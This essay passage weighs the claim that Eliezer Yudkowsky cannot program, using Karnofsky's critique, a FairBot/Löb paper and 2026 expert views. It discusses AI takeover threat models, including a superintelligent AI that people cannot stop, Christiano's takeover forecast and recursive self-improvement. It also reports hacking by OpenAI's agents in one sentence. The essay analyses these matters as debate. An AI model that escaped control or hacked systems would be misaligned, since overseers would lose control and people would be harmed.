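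The C++ article should also count as evidence. If a competent programmer were three times as likely as an incompetent one to have written it, the 42% would rise to about 68% and the 23% to about 48%. The factor of three is also invented, and a working C++ programmer who read the article closely could suggest a better figure.

### Where this leaves the three claims

The literal claim is false. It could be true only if Yudkowsky had made up html2html, the program for his web pages and a detailed history of learning to code, all before the anonymous expert made the accusation in 2010, and if someone else had written the C++.

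The claim that Yudkowsky lacks the ability to program is unproven. In 2001 he was probably a capable self-taught programmer who understood C++ well and had written at least one complicated program. It is unknown whether he met the standard of a competent professional, because no complete program of his is available to read and no colleague has described working on code with him. No evidence found from after 2001 directly concerns his skill.

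The claim about Yudkowsky's track record holds. He conceded it in 2000, Flare produced no release that would change it, and no substantial software or notable AI system by him has appeared since. A script for web pages is not a counterexample, and the Causality package would be at most a small one, even if a copy credited to him were found.

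## Whether arguments about AI risk need a programmer behind them

Critics rarely bring up Yudkowsky's missing software for its own sake. They usually mean it as a reason to discount his warnings about AI. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Yudkowsky has released no substantial software and built no notable AI system.
2. If someone has done neither, other people can safely ignore what he says about the dangers of AI.
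3. So people can safely ignore Yudkowsky's warnings.

Line 1 is the track-record claim, which is true. Critics almost never state line 2, and the argument fails without it.

Line 2 is too strong as written, because it would also dismiss a mathematician who found an error in a safety proof. A weaker, more plausible version is that if someone has never built software, his word alone is little reason to believe what he says about AI. That supports only the conclusion that people shouldn't take Yudkowsky's word about AI, and it has no bearing on an argument they can check for themselves.

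Most people can't check every argument, so the weaker version still matters. One LessWrong user defended judging Yudkowsky's ideas partly by their origin, saying that peer review would otherwise be pointless. The user was right that people need shortcuts, but peer review is an odd example, because reviewers read the work itself and many journals and conferences hide the author's name from them. Whether Yudkowsky's software record is a good shortcut depends on what he is claiming.

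### Leading the construction of a safe AI

His programming record matters most if the claim is that he could lead a team building a safe AI. Yudkowsky set very demanding requirements for that team in "So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer", a page from about 2003 that a machine-learning researcher later described to Jeff Kaufman as a crank's work. *Yudkowsky and MIRI* quotes it at length. Yudkowsky wrote that there might be a few places for "nongeniuses", who would write the parts that did not involve deep questions about AI. Even they would need "programming ability, experience, and sustained reliable output". He was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful", and he added that he had written much of the page to scare people away.

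In a later LessWrong discussion, several sympathetic readers said the page had put them off offering the institute their help. Another was struck by the contrast between a warning that the world's best programmers might not be good enough and the announcement that they would probably work in Java, an ordinary business language. Yudkowsky explained that he had wanted a fast, commercially well-supported language other than C++. He had since changed his mind about how much the choice mattered, because "AI is not a coding problem". When Kaufman asked him about the page in 2017, he compared it to an old scientific paper whose author would now say something different but would not retract it.

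If AI is not a coding problem, the lack of software written by Yudkowsky is less damaging. But he reached that view after his institute had planned to write the code, and critics could fairly ask whether he met the standard he set for his staff.

Holden Karnofsky made a more careful case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He thought that the institute had passed up chances to test itself, and suggested that it produce harmless but clearly impressive innovations, preferably ones that would sell. A good piece of software would have qualified. He worried that complicated plans usually fail when nothing corrects them along the way. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked a formal argument for the safety of the institute's AI, he would still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%.

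Karnofsky quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, who drew a comparison with cryptography. Cryptographers sometimes prove that a scheme is secure and later discover that the proof, or their definition of "secure", was wrong. Programmers find many of their mistakes when a program crashes, but a theorist of machines that do not yet exist can be wrong for decades without noticing. This is the best reason to care about the missing software, and it has more to do with practice at being corrected than with skill at writing code. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or wrong but not yet clearly answered in writing.

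One defence of Yudkowsky in the 2011 LessWrong discussion was that he is a theorist of Friendly AI rather than an engineer. That is a good defence of someone who writes about AI, but in 2000 he proposed to lead its construction, and for that role the defence is poor. Another defence was that his organisation mattered more than any code. In support, one user cited the $1.1 million that the investor Peter Thiel had given the institute as a sign of Yudkowsky's potential.

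Another user answered that the money "shows marketing skill", which may not carry over to other fields. A third doubted that Thiel had accepted the argument about AI, since in 2006 he had promised $3.5 million to anti-ageing research. Somebody also asked for the greatest technical accomplishment of anyone at the institute. These are reasonable objections. The head of a research group does need to raise money and recruit people, but a successful appeal doesn't show whether the group will build anything that works.

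GiveWell (2011) published a conversation in which Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead developer of general AI. According to Tallinn, Looks had told AI developers at an Oxford conference that they "really should listen to what Eliezer Yudkowsky says". Karnofsky, who heard this from Tallinn, still listed a lack of impressive endorsements among his complaints a year later. Looks was recommending that developers listen to Yudkowsky, which is a much weaker endorsement than trusting him to build general AI.

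### Forecasting how trained systems will behave

Nearly all leading AI systems now use deep learning. Their developers write a program that trains a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, by changing the numbers until the network does well on examples. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows, so an excellent programmer could still have little idea how it will behave. Experience training neural networks would make Yudkowsky's forecasts about them more credible, but having sold a popular accounting program in 2001 would hardly do so.

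In 2025, a critic commenting on MIRI's fundraising appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that Yudkowsky had no training or research experience in deep learning and had not shown that he understood it. The critic said that some experts thought he got even the basics wrong, and that he had replied to them without defending his technical point. The critic also recalled him preferring symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules, as late as 2015 or 2016, and complained that he had never explained why he changed his mind.

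The part about symbolic AI is doubtful. Another user quoted a 2008 post in which Yudkowsky said that traditional symbolic systems would not produce general intelligence even on a computer "the size of the moon". In January 2026 the critic added a note saying they had misremembered important details of the old exchanges and that readers should treat the recollections as unreliable.

Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, answered the wider charge, while stressing that he couldn't speak for Yudkowsky with authority. He said that the method of building an AI had never been central to the argument. In his view, any system powerful enough to end wars or extend human life would be very hard to make safe, and deep learning made this harder because developers understand a trained network less well than a program they wrote. He compared the forecast to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger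 than any human. A spectator can't predict its moves but can be confident that it will win.

The comparison helps explain why someone might forecast an outcome without knowing the details. But people know from watching many games that Stockfish wins, and nobody has watched a superintelligent AI compete with humanity. Another user pointed out that MIRI predicts AI will very probably kill everyone, which is much more specific than predicting that AI will be hard to make safe. The user argued that MIRI has to address how real systems work to rule out other outcomes, such as an AI that strikes a bargain with people, or one that has no goals of its own and acts as a tool. This is a strong reply because more specific forecasts require more technical knowledge.

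Sabien also said that experts were split on the danger and that many respected ones thought Yudkowsky worth listening to. He named Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The critic replied that Hinton shared the concern about AI but had never, as far as the critic knew, vouched for Yudkowsky's understanding of deep learning, and asked Sabien to name a leading expert who had. No example has turned up. This is a reason not to accept Yudkowsky's detailed forecasts on trust, though it doesn't show that he misunderstands the subject.

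In *More Was Possible*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Clara Collier made a related criticism that doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's qualifications. She credited him with admitting that he had been wrong to doubt neural networks, but objected that MIRI's conclusions had stayed the same since 2008 even though the technology had changed completely. She suggested, for instance, that systems trained on human writing might pick up human values from it. MIRI's staff say that the book's supplementary material answers this point.

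Yudkowsky's past forecasts are also better evidence than his past software. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) noted that he once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The reviewer added, correctly, that someone can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right", but a failed forecast of catastrophe should make people more cautious about the next one.

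### Arguments that readers can check

Karnofsky summarised the institute's central argument as follows. Somebody may create an AI vastly more intelligent than people. It will probably try to maximise a utility function, which is a measure of how good an outcome is, and people will be unable to stop it. The things humans value are a tiny part of what such a function could reward, so unless its designers take great care, the AI will pursue something else and in effect wipe people out.

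A reader can look for the weak step in an argument without knowing who wrote it. Karnofsky looked for one and questioned whether the AI would pursue anything at all. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. He thought a far more intelligent program could work the same way, calculating the best action and showing it to a person instead of carrying it out. He expected most advanced AI to take this form. Developers have since built many systems that act on their own. Arthur Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview for the French newspaper *Libération*, listed hacking by OpenAI's agents among the recent events in the field. Karnofsky's expectation therefore now looks wrong, although his distinction is still sensible.

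Another example is Yudkowsky's argument about self-improvement, which he set out for the science journalist John Horgan in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. Suppose that each improvement an AI makes to itself lets it find another one *k* times as large. If *k* stays at 0.5, the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which never exceeds twice the first improvement. If *k* stays above 1, every improvement is larger than the last, and the AI's ability keeps growing until something else limits it.

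Anyone can check that arithmetic, but it doesn't determine the value of *k*. Yudkowsky offered indirect evidence that *k* might be high, such as the fact that chess programs kept improving after they had passed human players. People who have spent years trying to improve AI systems probably know more about *k*. So even a conceptual argument can contain a step where experience matters, and readers need to find that step before they can tell whose experience would help.

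### A theorem about programs

Yudkowsky also co-wrote a paper that proves a mathematical result about programs, which holds whether or not anyone has ever run one. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) studies a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In this version, the players are programs that can read each other's source code before choosing.

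Earlier researchers had described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It is safe but fragile, because two versions with trivial differences will defect against each other. A program could instead run its opponent's code to predict the opponent's move, but if the opponent did the same, neither would finish.

The paper's FairBot looks for a proof, in a standard formal system of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on a proof about the other, and it might seem that they could just as easily both defect. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, rules this out. It applies to any sentence S for which the system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", and it guarantees that the system can then prove S itself. The argument goes as follows:

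1. Let S be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If S has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, because that is what its code tells it to do. So if S is provable, S is true.
3. The formal system can prove step 2, since it follows directly from the code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove S.
5. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

The two programs need not be identical or even written in the same programming language. FairBot also cannot be exploited, provided that the arithmetic proves only true statements. But it cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, when it could have earned more by defecting.

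A second program, PrudentBot, fixes this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This proof can assume that arithmetic is consistent. Without that assumption, PrudentBot could not prove that FairBot defects against the defector, because arithmetic alone can't rule out a false proof that the defector cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that cooperates with everyone.

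Other researchers can use this work without asking whether its authors program well. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives FairBot's cooperation again in an appendix, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* lists programs like FairBot among the ways to avoid the fragility of cooperating only with exact copies. The original paper's authors also wrote a Haskell program that works out how players like FairBot would behave, but the proof doesn't depend on it, and the paper doesn't identify who wrote the code.

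The paper is only modest evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. He was one of six authors, and Vladimir Slepnev had already proved the result about FairBot in an unpublished draft. The main proofs also assume players that can always find out whether a statement is provable, which no real computer can do, although the paper explains that versions with limited searches exist. Most arguments about AI risk have no proof to check, so Karnofsky's worry about uncorrected theory applies more strongly to them.

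### What the line does in debate

People who say that Yudkowsky can't program are usually deciding whom to listen to before they look at any argument. This saves time, but it can lead them to dismiss good arguments and leave bad ones unchallenged. Karnofsky thought from the start that the institute's case skipped important steps, but for a long time he gave his own view little weight and left the debate to people he considered better qualified. If he had kept deferring to them, the institute would have lost one of its most useful critics.

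The claim that Yudkowsky cannot program also draws replies about him personally. Some people answered the anonymous expert of 2010 by discussing Yudkowsky's web-page script or contest scores, which they could have done without reading the expert's objection to the institute's reasoning.

Yudkowsky gave his general answer to personal arguments in the interview with Horgan, who had called belief in a coming superintelligence escapist. He replied that Horgan was trying to "forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". Some people will be escapist whether or not superintelligence is possible, so finding a few of them is very little evidence about whether it is. By the same reasoning, some people who can't program would warn about AI whether or not it was dangerous. This answer works well for arguments but less well for forecasts, because a forecaster who knows the subject should be right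 more often than one who doesn't.

Reviews of Yudkowsky's 2025 book differed in how much attention they gave him. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* devoted some space to his Harry Potter fan fiction and the people it influenced, while The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* said that the only question that matters is whether the book is correct. A review in Lawfare called the book's thesis unproven because it leaves open how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. No known review bases its verdict on whether Yudkowsky can program.

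Critics also make similar criticisms of other people. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf in 2026 that superintelligence is a science-fiction term. He said that many of the young people at AI companies who talk about AI risk "aren't really engineers" and come from philosophy or the humanities. He may be right about them, but some of the people giving the same warning helped invent the technology.

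### Builders on both sides

Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning. They now disagree about where the technology is leading. At a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026, Hinton said that people do not know how to keep a superintelligent AI under control (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Bengio gave a similar warning the same month (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

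The main speaker in Toronto was Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and one of Yudkowsky's co-authors on the FairBot paper. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Christiano saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By that he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He put the risk for the following year alone at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

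LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded AMI Labs, has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). *Yann LeCun: "AI rule over humanity is science fiction"* (Park, 2026), a Korean news report, covers the reasons he gave in Seoul on 12 October. He said that current AI is not intelligent enough to control humanity and, outside mathematics and software, mostly reproduces what people already know. He also said that developers can adjust language models not to give dangerous answers. And because AI improves gradually in many fields, he argued, no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over.

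Christiano and LeCun both have a record of building AI, so someone who trusts only people with such a record can't use it to choose between them, but might be able to choose by comparing their reasons. LeCun's remark about the intelligence of current systems doesn't address Christiano's forecast, which was about the next three years. LeCun's claim that progress will stay gradual is relevant to that forecast, and people can test the claim by watching how quickly new systems improve.
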